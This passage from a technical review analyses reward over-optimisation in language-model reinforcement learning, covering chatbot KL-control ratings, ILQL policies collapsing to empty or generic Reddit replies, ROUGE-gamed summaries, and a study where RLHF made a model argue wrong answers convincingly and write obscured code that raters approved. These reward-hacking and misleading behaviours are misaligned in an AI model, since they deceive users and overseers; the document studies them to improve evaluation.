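The last term favours varied choices. The middle term is the log-probability under the reference model, and it counteracts the overestimation. This term is -2.3 for a token with a reference probability of 0.1 and -13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million, so an overestimate of 4 on this scale cannot make the improbable token score higher. The reference model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including those for which the dataset has no evidence.

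The penalty is much weaker against fluent replies that are missing from the dataset, because the reference model was trained on films and Reddit, not on the collected conversations. Kumar and colleagues instead base their constraint on the dataset. They let the policy choose freely among actions that the data support, and warn that forcing it to match how often each action appears in the data can be too restrictive.

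Jaques and colleagues tested KL-control in two variants. The Q-learning variant adds the two log-probability terms to the reward and keeps the maximum in the target. Psi-learning, which *Sequence Tutor* (2016) had adapted to sequence generation, replaces the maximum with a sum over all tokens:

$$\Psi(s_t,a_t) = \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp \Psi(s_{t+1}, a')$$

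The policy then chooses each token with a probability proportional to $\exp \Psi$. Jaques and colleagues argue that this reduces overestimation because it avoids a hard maximum over noisy estimates. The argument depends on the $\log \pi_0$ term in $\Psi$, which turns a sum of exponentials into an average weighted by the reference probabilities. Without that term, the logarithm of the sum would never be smaller than the largest estimate. For ten equally good tokens with a reference probability of 0.1 each, and the same random errors as before, the maximum overstates their value by 1.5 on average, and the logarithm of the weighted average overstates it by about 0.4.

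### Ratings with and without KL-control

For the 2020 evaluation, 80 crowdworkers chatted with the policies for at least six turns each and then rated them on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether replies fit the conversation) and empathy. They gave 600 sets of ratings, 40 for each policy. The last column below gives an automatic score, in standard deviations from the mean, for the users' side of the conversation, including sentiment and laughter.

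| Policy | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total | User reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
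| KL-control, Q-learning | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Psi-learning | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

(The pessimistic version computes each target estimate five times with random parts of the network switched off and keeps the lowest. The batch-constrained version draws candidate tokens from the reference model and picks the one with the highest Q-value.)

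Plain Q-learning produced a policy that asked questions at every turn and always used the maximum number of tokens. When asked what was up, it began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Its next reply included "you are so good for you... you are so good". The repetition penalties should have discouraged this, but they ignore stop words, which are very common words. A standard list of stop words includes every repeated word in that second reply except "good".

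The policy exploited the question reward, but overestimation probably also contributed. A question mark and a question word were enough to earn the full question reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the questions were garbled. The reward the policy earned from users was also close to average. Jaques and colleagues do not report the total reward that each policy reached, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

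Plain Q-learning received a total rating of 8.70. Adding KL-control raised the rating to 12.18 with Q-learning and to 11.30 with Psi-learning. The 95% confidence interval for KL-control with Q-learning does not overlap the interval for plain Q-learning, while the interval for Psi-learning just touches it. Pessimism by itself gained 0.68 points, well within the margin of error. The reference model, which had no reward training, scored highest at 16.03, so KL-control with Q-learning recovered a little under half of what plain Q-learning had lost.

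The 2019 study, which used 90 raters, 718 ratings and conversations of at least three turns, had similar results. Its reference model was a larger network that had also learned to track sentiment and meaning. The original table omits that model's score, but according to a footnote, the trained policies did not beat it in rated quality. The 2020 appendix gives the missing score.

| Policy, 2019 ratings | Fluency | Diversity | Total | User reward |
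|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 | −0.05 |
| Plain Q-learning | 2.36 | 2.20 | 10.92 | 0.00 |
| KL-control, Q-learning | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 | 0.01 |
| KL-control, Psi-learning | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 | 0.03 |

(The published total for plain Q-learning is 11.91, but its five ratings add up to 10.92.) Psi-learning scored slightly higher here and slightly lower in 2020, both times within the margin of error, so the two studies give no reason to prefer either variant.

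### Fluency and diversity catch different failures

In the 2020 ratings, plain Q-learning and the two KL-control policies had similar fluency scores (2.85 against 2.88 and 2.73), but plain Q-learning scored much lower on diversity (1.15 against 2.65 and 2.30). Batch-constrained Q-learning had the highest diversity of any trained policy but the lowest fluency, and Jaques and colleagues describe its varied output as random. Both scales were therefore needed to detect both failures.

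(The batch-constrained result says little about the method in general. Jaques and colleagues had to adapt it from continuous actions to words, and left out a component that they say may be critical. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later introduced a discrete version that beat the other offline methods on several Atari games.)

Oddly, raters found garbled questions about as fluent as the plausible sentences of the KL-control policies. Each fluency score covers a whole conversation, so raters may have marked down a KL-control policy for stilted or repetitive exchanges even if its individual sentences were grammatical. The near-tie may also be noise, since the 2019 ratings do show a fluency gap and the intervals extend about half a point on either side. The modest fluency gain that the paper attributes to pessimistic targets may be noise too, since fluency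 rose from 2.36 to 2.46 in the 2019 ratings but fell from 2.85 to 2.15 in the 2020 ones.

Live conversation has an advantage too, because raters who see at least six replies in a row can notice when a policy keeps repeating itself. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the group, argues for interactive ratings because judgements of finished conversations miss much of what a user experiences.

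The automatic measures matched the raters' judgments of repetition. All the trained policies repeated themselves more than the reference model, including those with KL-control, even though the two repetition penalties made up 30% of the reward weights. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the policies to settle on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. Divergence from the reference model also indicated a problem with plain Q-learning, as it rose throughout training. It stayed lower with KL-control, but those policies still lost about four points in the 2020 ratings.

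### Where the reward and the raters disagree

In the 2020 results, Psi-learning with KL-control scored highest on user reward, and plain Q-learning scored higher than the reference model. Human raters ranked the reference model first and plain Q-learning last. KL-control improved on plain Q-learning by both measures, but reward training improved on the reference model only when measured by user reward.

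The upvotes and downvotes that users gave during the evaluation matched the total ratings more closely, ranking the six policies in the same order except that the bottom two were swapped. None of the eight rewards counted votes directly, so the votes are close to a held-out reward, although the same people gave both the votes and the ratings.

Jaques and colleagues also trained eight policies on one reward each, all with KL-control and Psi-learning. The policy trained for positive sentiment in its own replies got the highest user reward of the eight (0.14) but the lowest total rating (12.05). The policy trained for word overlap with the user's message got the lowest user reward (−0.18) and the second-highest rating (14.60). In a sample conversation that suggests why, a KL-control policy wishes the user a great day, and the user replies "oh thank you that's very sweet of you". A policy can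 get user reward through politeness and compliments even if the conversation is dull. KL-control does little to prevent such phrases, just as the KL penalty did little to prevent stock praise in the film reviews.

The best-rated of the eight policies learned only to avoid repetition. Its total rating of 15.48 is close to the reference model's 16.03, though different people probably rated the two. Each rater scored seven or eight policies, and the total of 600 ratings is consistent with 40 people scoring seven policies and another 40 scoring eight.

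If the same 40 people rated all the policies in the main comparison, strict and generous raters affect every row alike, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. However, the intervals reflect disagreement between raters but not variation between training runs, and Jaques and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the chatbots. They also chose among three stopping points for each policy, and among three sets of reward weights, by chatting with the results themselves. The crowdworkers therefore rated policies that had already passed a human check, and a developer who picked the stopping point by automatic reward might have ended up with worse ones.

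## Reddit replies trained offline on toxicity and upvotes

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell et al., 2022) trains policies on a fixed set of Reddit comments to write harmless or popular replies. Its method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), takes a model that imitates the comments and shifts its token probabilities according to learned values. The appendix lists each policy's entropy next to its reward, so readers can see how much variety was lost with each gain in reward. Snell and colleagues did not train a policy with online PPO, so the results don't show whether a policy scored on its own new text would have had the same problems.

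### What the rewards measure

The policy reads a parent comment from a thread and writes a reply. It receives its reward at the end of the reply, and single tokens earn nothing. The code released with the paper, Sea-Snell's *Implicit Language Q Learning*, documents four rewards:

- A toxicity filter that OpenAI offered with GPT-3 labels a comment 0 (not toxic), 1 (moderately toxic) or 2 (very toxic).
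- A noisy version of the filter changes every label of 1 to either 0 or 2, with equal probability.
- The real votes on Reddit give +1 to a comment with a positive score and −1 to a comment with a negative one.
- An upvote model, built on the text-analysis network RoBERTa, gives +1 or −1 according to the vote it predicts.

The noisy filter simulates the inconsistency of human judgements. If an experimenter discarded every comment labelled above 0 and trained a model to imitate the rest, half of the moderately toxic comments would survive by chance, and the model would learn to write more like them. A network that predicts the average label is less affected by the noise, because labels of 0 and 2 still average to 1.

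Real votes exist only for posted comments, and the lookup function returns an error for any other text. Snell and colleagues therefore trained some policies on real votes and scored their output with the upvote model. This makes the upvote model a held-out reward, although it was also trained on Reddit votes and may share their biases. It is also coarse, since a reply that barely counts as popular gets the same score as an excellent one.

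Sea-Snell documents each reward as a function of a single text. If that text is the reply alone, as it appears to be, the policy earns nothing for answering the parent comment, and a reply that suits every thread is worth as much as one that suits this thread. (The published scores use wider scales than these labels. The best toxicity score is 0 and toxic comments score below it, while upvote scores come close to 10.)

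### How learned values shift the token probabilities

ILQL starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the comments, and the resulting model serves as the reference model $\pi_0$. Training then adds two value estimates. $Q(s,a)$ again estimates the reward from writing token $a$ next, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward before choosing a token. The policy combines them at the moment of writing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

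At a strength of $\beta = 0$ the policy is the reference model, and increasing $\beta$ loosens the behaviour constraint. The coefficient on a KL penalty, also written $\beta$, has the opposite effect because it divides the value instead of multiplying it.

Suppose one token has a reference probability of 0.5 and another has 0.001, but the rarer token's value is 0.5 higher. At a strength of 8, the policy writes the rarer token about a ninth as often as the common one. At a strength of 32, it writes the rarer token nearly 18,000 times as often. The reference model then has practically no influence on this choice, so if the difference of 0.5 was an estimation error, the policy favors the rarer token because of that error.

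Training does not use the strength, so an experimenter can learn the values once and then sample at many strengths, without retraining, to trace how reward and variety trade off.

The values themselves come from a method for robots and games. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, describe two conflicting aims of offline training: the policy should improve on the behaviour in the dataset, yet it should stay close to that behaviour because value estimates are unreliable elsewhere. Implicit Q-learning therefore avoids the maximum over all tokens that plain Q-learning takes. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the observed reward plus the discounted $V$ of the next state, and it fits $V$ only to tokens that occur in the data, with a lopsided squared error:

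$$L(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)|\;u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, so $V$ settles at the average value of the tokens people chose. Raising $\tau$ above 0.5 moves $V$ towards the value of the better tokens. The estimate for $Q$ uses an ordinary squared error, so noise in the labels still averages out.

The single-step baseline corresponds to $\tau = 0.5$. It estimates the reward if the rest of the comment continues as people in the dataset usually wrote, and improves on their behaviour only when it picks the current token. ILQL instead estimates the reward if later tokens are also chosen well.

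Suppose that half of the comments in the data that start with a particular word stay harmless and score 0, while the other half turn nasty and score −2. The single-step method values the position after that word at −1. With $\tau = 0.9$, the value is −0.2, since a sensible writer could continue harmlessly.

Snell and colleagues also add a conservative term to the loss, $\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the token in the data. It lowers the values of all other tokens relative to $a$. This matters because the policy reweights every token in the vocabulary, so an unseen token with an inflated value could still become the most likely one when the reweighting is strong.

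### Reward and entropy on the toxicity task

| Policy | Toxicity reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the comments | −3.51 | 138 |
| ILQL, strength 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| ILQL, strength 32 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Single-step method, most collapsed setting | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Going from the fine-tuned model to ILQL at a strength of 8 raises reward by 3.39 points and lowers entropy by 59 nats, a gain of 0.057 points per nat lost. Increasing the strength to 32 adds the last 0.12 points and lowers entropy by another 77 nats, a gain of 0.0016 points per nat lost. The second step loses about 37 times as much entropy per point of reward. Readers can't see this from the reward alone, because it improves both times and ends with a perfect score.

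An entropy of 2.0 nats corresponds to an even choice among about seven replies. At 0.03 nats, a policy could write one reply 99.5% of the time and one other reply the rest of the time. Without the average reply lengths, one can't tell whether the policy with 79 nats at a strength of 8 became more repetitive or only briefer. Entropy covers the whole reply, so it falls when replies get shorter even if each token is as unpredictable as before. For example, if the fine-tuned model's replies averaged 40 tokens, its entropy would be about 3.5 nats per token, and 23-token replies with the same entropy per token would total about 79 nats.

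Low entropy could also come from a policy that writes one excellent, specific answer to each comment. If the estimate averages $-\log \pi(x)$ for replies to given parent comments, it measures how predictable a reply is once the parent is known. Such a policy would then have an entropy near zero, as does any model that always takes the most probable token. Only a diversity score pooled over replies to different comments would rule this out, but it is unlikely here because nothing in the reward appears to favour a specific answer.

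The table is also only a substitute for a reward-divergence frontier, because policies with the same entropy can have very different KL divergences, as the stock sentence and the gibberish string did in the first section.

### The single-step method probably wrote nothing

At its most collapsed, the single-step method had a BERTScore of 0.0. BERTScore compares a generated text with one that a person wrote. Zhang, Weinberger and colleagues, in *BERTScore*, replaced the usual matching of identical words with a comparison of contextual embeddings, which are vectors that represent each token in its sentence. With $m$ tokens $\hat{x}_i$ in the generated text and $n$ tokens $x_j$ in the human text, the score is

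$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(\hat{x}_i, x_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(\hat{x}_i, x_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Even very bad sentences almost never score near zero, but an empty text does, because the software has nothing to compare. IQraQasim10 (2023) quotes the warning "Empty candidate sentence detected; setting raw BERTscores to 0" in *Warning*, a question to the maintainers of a program that uses the metric.

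It is therefore a reasonable inference, though not something Snell and colleagues' figures prove, that the policy ended its reply before writing a word. An empty reply can't be toxic, so it earns the full reward. The method's BERTScore of 0.14 at a strength of 16 points the same way. If ordinary replies score about 0.82 and empty ones 0, an average of 0.14 means that about five replies in six were empty. (Software versions can matter for such detective work. The release notes in PyPI's *bert score* list a fix, in version 0.3.10, for empty texts that received a recall above zero.)

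The way the single-step method computes values could explain why it favored ending replies at once so strongly. Its value for an opening word averages over everything people in the dataset wrote next, which for almost any word includes something toxic. Ending the reply at once carries no such risk. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, the opening word has a value of −1 under the single-step method and −0.2 under ILQL with $\tau = 0.9$, while stopping has a value of 0. At a strength of 16, these gaps multiply the relative probability of stopping by about 8.9 million for the single-step method and about 25 for ILQL. This explanation fits the pattern in the results, but an experiment would have to vary $\tau$ alone to confirm it.

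This failure was easy to detect, but not from the toxicity reward. The average length would have been close to zero, and anyone who opened the file of outputs would have noticed the problem.

### Upvotes, where a held-out reward caught one collapse and missed the other

When Snell and colleagues trained on real votes and scored with the upvote model, the single-step policy's score fell from 6.23 to 0.09 as the strength grew. ILQL's score rose to 9.83, with an entropy of 0.18 nats. A policy with that entropy might write one reply about 96% of the time and a single alternative the rest of the time.

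Both policies had collapsed, but the held-out reward revealed only the collapse of the single-step policy. That policy had settled on text that its own value estimates wrongly favored, and the upvote model did not predict that this text would be popular. A held-out reward is useful for catching this kind of error. ILQL, however, settled on text that the upvote model scored highly. An average over separate replies can't show that nearly all of them are the same, so a better upvote model would have made no difference here. Measuring entropy would have revealed both collapses.

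It is hard to tell from the score of 0.09 what share of replies counted as popular, because the upvote scale is unclear. The share is about half if the scale runs from −10 to 10, as a rescaling of the documented labels would suggest, and about one in a hundred if it runs from 0 to 10. The 0 to 10 scale is more consistent with a collapsed policy, because a single repeated reply should be classified the same way nearly every time, provided that the upvote model scores the reply alone.

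### Why ROUGE-L collapsed and BERTScore did not

Two measures of similarity to human replies gave conflicting results as the strength grew. ROUGE-L fell from 7 to 0.15, which would suggest that the text had lost almost all resemblance to human replies, but BERTScore's $F_1$ fell only from 0.82 to 0.81.

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to the length of each text. If a two-word reply shares one word with a human reply of 30 words, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/30, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.0625, or about 6 on a scale to 100. On that scale, an average of 0.15 would mean that about one such reply in 42 shared a word with the human one. The starting value of 7 is also low. Some of that original overlap probably came from words such as "the" and "to", which two long comments share even when their subjects are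 unrelated. A policy that switches to short stock replies loses this overlap.

BERTScore hardly moved because its raw values occupy a narrow band. The developers' notes that PyUp reproduces concede that, with RoBERTa models, the metric ranks texts correctly but gives good and bad ones very similar numbers. In *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a discussion on the forum of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a user had compared "who are you" with "look at the dogs" and obtained 0.86. Unrelated sentences can thus score higher than the Reddit policies did before they collapsed, so there was little room to fall. (The comparison is rough, because sentence length and the underlying model both affect the score.)

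The developers recommend rescaling the score by subtracting a baseline $b$ and dividing by $1-b$. With a baseline of 0.80, used here for illustration, 0.82 becomes 0.10 and 0.81 becomes 0.05. The drop of 0.01 in the original score halves the rescaled score, although that score was already poor.

Neither metric suits the task well. Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where the source sentence or image largely determines what a correct text must contain. A Reddit comment can have many good replies, most of which only slightly resemble the one somebody posted. The two metrics can still be useful together for detecting collapse. BERTScore dropped to zero for what were probably empty replies, and ROUGE-L dropped when the policy still wrote something but no longer used the words people use. A single threshold on BERTScore, such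 as a 10% fall, would have caught the empty replies but missed the other collapse.

### What the human raters could judge

Raters found none of 164 comments from the strongly optimised ILQL policy toxic. With 95% confidence, this puts the true rate below about 1.8%. The policy had therefore not learned to produce toxic text that OpenAI's filter missed, and the proxy matched human judgement on the quality it was meant to measure. If this policy was as narrow as the one with 2.0 nats, the raters were mostly judging the same few sentences repeatedly.

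The raters also compared the diversity of ILQL policies, and in 282 of 289 comparisons (97.6%) they judged the weakly optimised policy more diverse than the strongly optimised one. This is far above the level of agreement people usually reach on text quality. Ordinary readers could thus easily see the loss of entropy when asked to compare diversity, which toxicity ratings of single comments do not measure.

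The human check failed for upvotes because raters could not reliably judge which comments would be popular. This isn't surprising, since votes on Reddit depend on the community, the timing and the mood of the thread, which crowdworkers can't see in the text. As a result, there are no reliable human ratings to check ILQL's score of 9.83 against. The evidence that the policy had gone wrong comes from its entropy and the comparisons with human text.

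### Whether a safe, generic reply counts as exploitation

One could argue that the collapsed ILQL policy did not exploit the reward on the toxicity task. The experimenters specified that replies should not be toxic, and human raters confirm that the policy's replies are not. On this view, anyone who also wanted relevant and varied replies should have included those qualities in the reward.

The defence leaves out the fact that the reward did not require the collapse. Every harmless reply scores 0, so an enormous number of replies tie for the highest score. A policy that reweighted whole replies very strongly by their true reward would write what the fine-tuned model writes, minus the toxic replies. If half of the fine-tuned model's replies were harmless, this policy would score 0.00 with a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and would keep most of the model's 138 nats of entropy. Even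 if only one reply in a hundred were harmless, the divergence would be just 4.6 nats.

ILQL at a strength of 32 reached the same score with 2.0 nats of entropy, so most of the narrowing must come from the value estimates. Some of the differences in estimated value between harmless tokens are noise. Others reflect real risks, because a word that often precedes an insult in the data gets a lower value even if the policy would never go on to write the insult. A high strength amplifies both kinds of difference until the policy is nearly certain which token to write. On this account, the policy over-exploited its own learned values, much as plain Q-learning did in the chatbot experiments, and the constraint didn't prevent this because the high strength had made its effect negligible.

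The upvote task is a harder case because comments don't tie. Some are more likely than others to end with a positive score, and a reply that hardly anybody would downvote may be the best answer to the objective as written. Repeating it in every thread would then be a fault of the objective. Readers would presumably start to downvote the comment once they noticed it everywhere, but neither the recorded votes nor the upvote model can reflect that reaction.

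Both policies count as degenerate under the definition used for these experiments, since they raised the proxy reward through generic text, but they need different remedies. On toxicity, a tighter constraint is enough, because a strength of 8 already removes 97% of the fine-tuned model's penalty and retains more than half of its entropy. On upvotes, the experimenters would have to change the reward so that it depends on the parent comment. They could test whether the change had worked by shuffling the replies between threads, scoring them again, and checking whether the reward falls.

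## Summaries and answers judged by human readers

In the experiments so far, human raters noticed incoherent film reviews and repetitive chatbots but could not tell which Reddit comments would be popular. What they catch depends on the question they are asked and whether they can check their answer.

### The best ROUGE score and the least readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure from the Reddit experiments, computed against a human-written summary. For each article the policy writes one summary $\hat{y}$ by always taking the most probable token, and samples a second one, $y^s$. The loss compares their rewards:

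$$L_{\text{reward}} = (r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s))\,\log \pi(y^s)$$

If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, training makes it more likely. There is no KL penalty. A mixed version adds the supervised loss, which is the negative log-probability of the human summary:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The supervised weight of 0.0016 does not necessarily make the supervised term negligible, because the two losses have very different magnitudes. The term constrains the policy's behaviour by tying it to the training data rather than to a frozen reference model.

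| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model has the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often end in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", yet its ROUGE-1 is 50. The supervised model's summary of the same article scores 42, and the mixed model's scores 44. Words such as "race" and "in" also occur in the human summary, so a fragment that contains them can still add to the measured overlap.

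Paulus and colleagues did not use ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, in training, but it still barely indicated the problem. The reward-only model scored higher on it than the supervised model and 0.07 lower than the mixed model. A diversity score computed within each summary could also have missed the problem. At test time, they prevented any three-token sequence from repeating within a summary, so distinct-3 within a summary was necessarily 1 for all three models.

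Five crowdworkers rated the summaries of each of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10. They saw the article and the human summary, but did not know which model had written each summary. The paper reports no agreement figures or error margins, but the readability gap of 2.58 points is too large to be due to chance. Even if the ratings were spread as widely as the scale allows, the standard error of the difference between two independent averages over 100 articles would be about 0.6. The mixed model's lead of 0.28 over the supervised model is much less certain.

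Relevance fell by only 0.82, so a study that measured only relevance would have made the damage look mild. Neither question measures whether the summary is true. The mixed model's summary of the same race contains a readable enough but false sentence, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

(The ratings had some effect on later work. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only model's scores out of its comparison because of the poor readability.)

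### Preference falls while the reward model predicts a rise

One response to the failure of ROUGE is to learn the reward from people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labellers compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on their choices. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_1$ and a rejected one $y_0$, the loss is

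$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first summary, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. This puts the reward model's prediction and the labellers' actual choices on the same scale.

To find out how far one can trust the prediction, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with PPO against an early version of the reward model, varied the KL coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the results with the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. With this reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more of it, actual preference fell away from the prediction and turned down, until a higher predicted preference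 meant a lower actual one. The turn came before the most heavily optimised policy, which had a divergence of 250 nats. (Later experiments fitted curves to this rise and fall.)

Entropy cannot be negative, so by the identity in the first section KL is at most the length times the log of the perplexity. The summaries are limited to 48 tokens, so the divergence of 250 nats at that far end requires a perplexity under the supervised model of at least $\exp(250/48)$, or about 180. That is roughly 15 times the figure for human text in the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues. The policy must therefore have been writing strings that the supervised model would almost never produce, rather than bland stock sentences. A perplexity alarm would have caught these strings as surely as the labellers did.

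Perplexity, however, did not help Stiennon and colleagues tell a good summary from a slightly better one. When both summaries in a pair came from policies trained on human feedback, the supervised model's log-probability agreed with the labellers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. ROUGE agreed with them about 50% of the time on these pairs, compared with about 57% on pairs from supervised models. The reward model agreed with them 62% of the time, but the researchers had no measure more reliable than human judgement.

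The early reward model may have failed because its training data covered too narrow a range of policies. Apart from human and supervised summaries, it had learned only from the output of policies with divergences of up to 3.2 nats, so at 250 nats it was scoring text unlike anything in its data. The final reward model also learned from policies at up to 19 nats, and the final policies stayed within that range, at 14 and 18 nats. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The final reward model also had more data and better training settings, so the wider range may not fully explain the improvement.

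### Wrong answers that raters approve

In both summarisation experiments people noticed that the text had become worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could also make wrong answers harder to notice. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Stiennon and colleagues used.)

In the first task, the policy reads a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. Wen and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and used PPO to train the policy on one of two reward models. The task-specific model imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model writes a program, which earns the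 reward if it passes the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because student programmers in a pilot study checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

Raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, computed on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

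| Setting | Change in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

True correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. A developer who had only the approval ratings would have concluded that training worked. On questions with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

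The approval rate also understates the problem. In the first setting, it rose by 6.0 points while the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points, so approval of the remaining answers must have risen much less or fallen.

Before training, the policy often undermined its own wrong answers. In one case it defended answer A and then switched to B, and the rater noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more convincing. A fluency rating could not have caught this, and someone who scored the arguments for coherence would probably have recorded an improvement.

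The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but failed the first test its rater tried.

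### The dispute over the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argues that bugs in the training code may explain much of that evidence. On the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward correctness only by accident. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 87% of these excerpts contained too little information to settle the question. When a policy cannot find the answer and is rewarded for sounding right, it can learn little except how to sound convincing.

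Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but they used a newer model that could read whole passages, gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, to over 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming policy, for which they had found milder truncation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

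A control in the original study addresses a small part of the objection. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The policy could therefore learn to answer somewhat better in their set-up, but the flawed rewards did little to reinforce better answers.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, because a developer would normally give the reward model the text it needs. It weakens the finding about raters less, because that finding doesn't depend on how the policy learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers. Experienced, paid readers who had the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of those answers.

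### What each question can reveal

The three studies asked their raters different things, and each question needs different material to answer.

| Question | What the rater needs | Exploitation it can reveal | Exploitation it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The output | Fragments and gibberish | Fluent text that is false or ignores the prompt |
| Coherence | The output and usually the prompt | Contradictions, or text that doesn't follow from the prompt | A consistent case for a wrong answer |
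| Preference | Two outputs and the prompt | Any fault that the rater notices and minds | Faults outweighed by length or tone |
| Correctness | The source or a set of tests, and time | False answers | True but generic answers |

The same label can refer to different qualities in different experiments. In the film-review experiment, coherence ratings fell when the policy wrote praise that had little to do with the opening. Stiennon and colleagues defined coherence as how easy a summary is to understand by itself, so a clear summary of the wrong post would get full marks for coherence. They covered that case with separate ratings for accuracy and coverage. A summary that adds anything absent from the post, however small, can get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy.

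The order in which raters read the material also matters. Before each comparison, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers who had not yet seen the post write down what they thought a summary meant. Someone who already knows the story fills the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them. A rater who reads the policy's argument before the passage has a similar problem, because the argument influences which lines they look for.

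Overall preference is the broadest judgement to ask of raters and the hardest to interpret, since each rater decides how much each fault counts. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room because an earlier summarisation project by some of the same researchers had ended with summaries that its labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

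### Agreement, sample size and time

Even so, labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same policy, to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest ones. Much of the disagreement was random. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%, and researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

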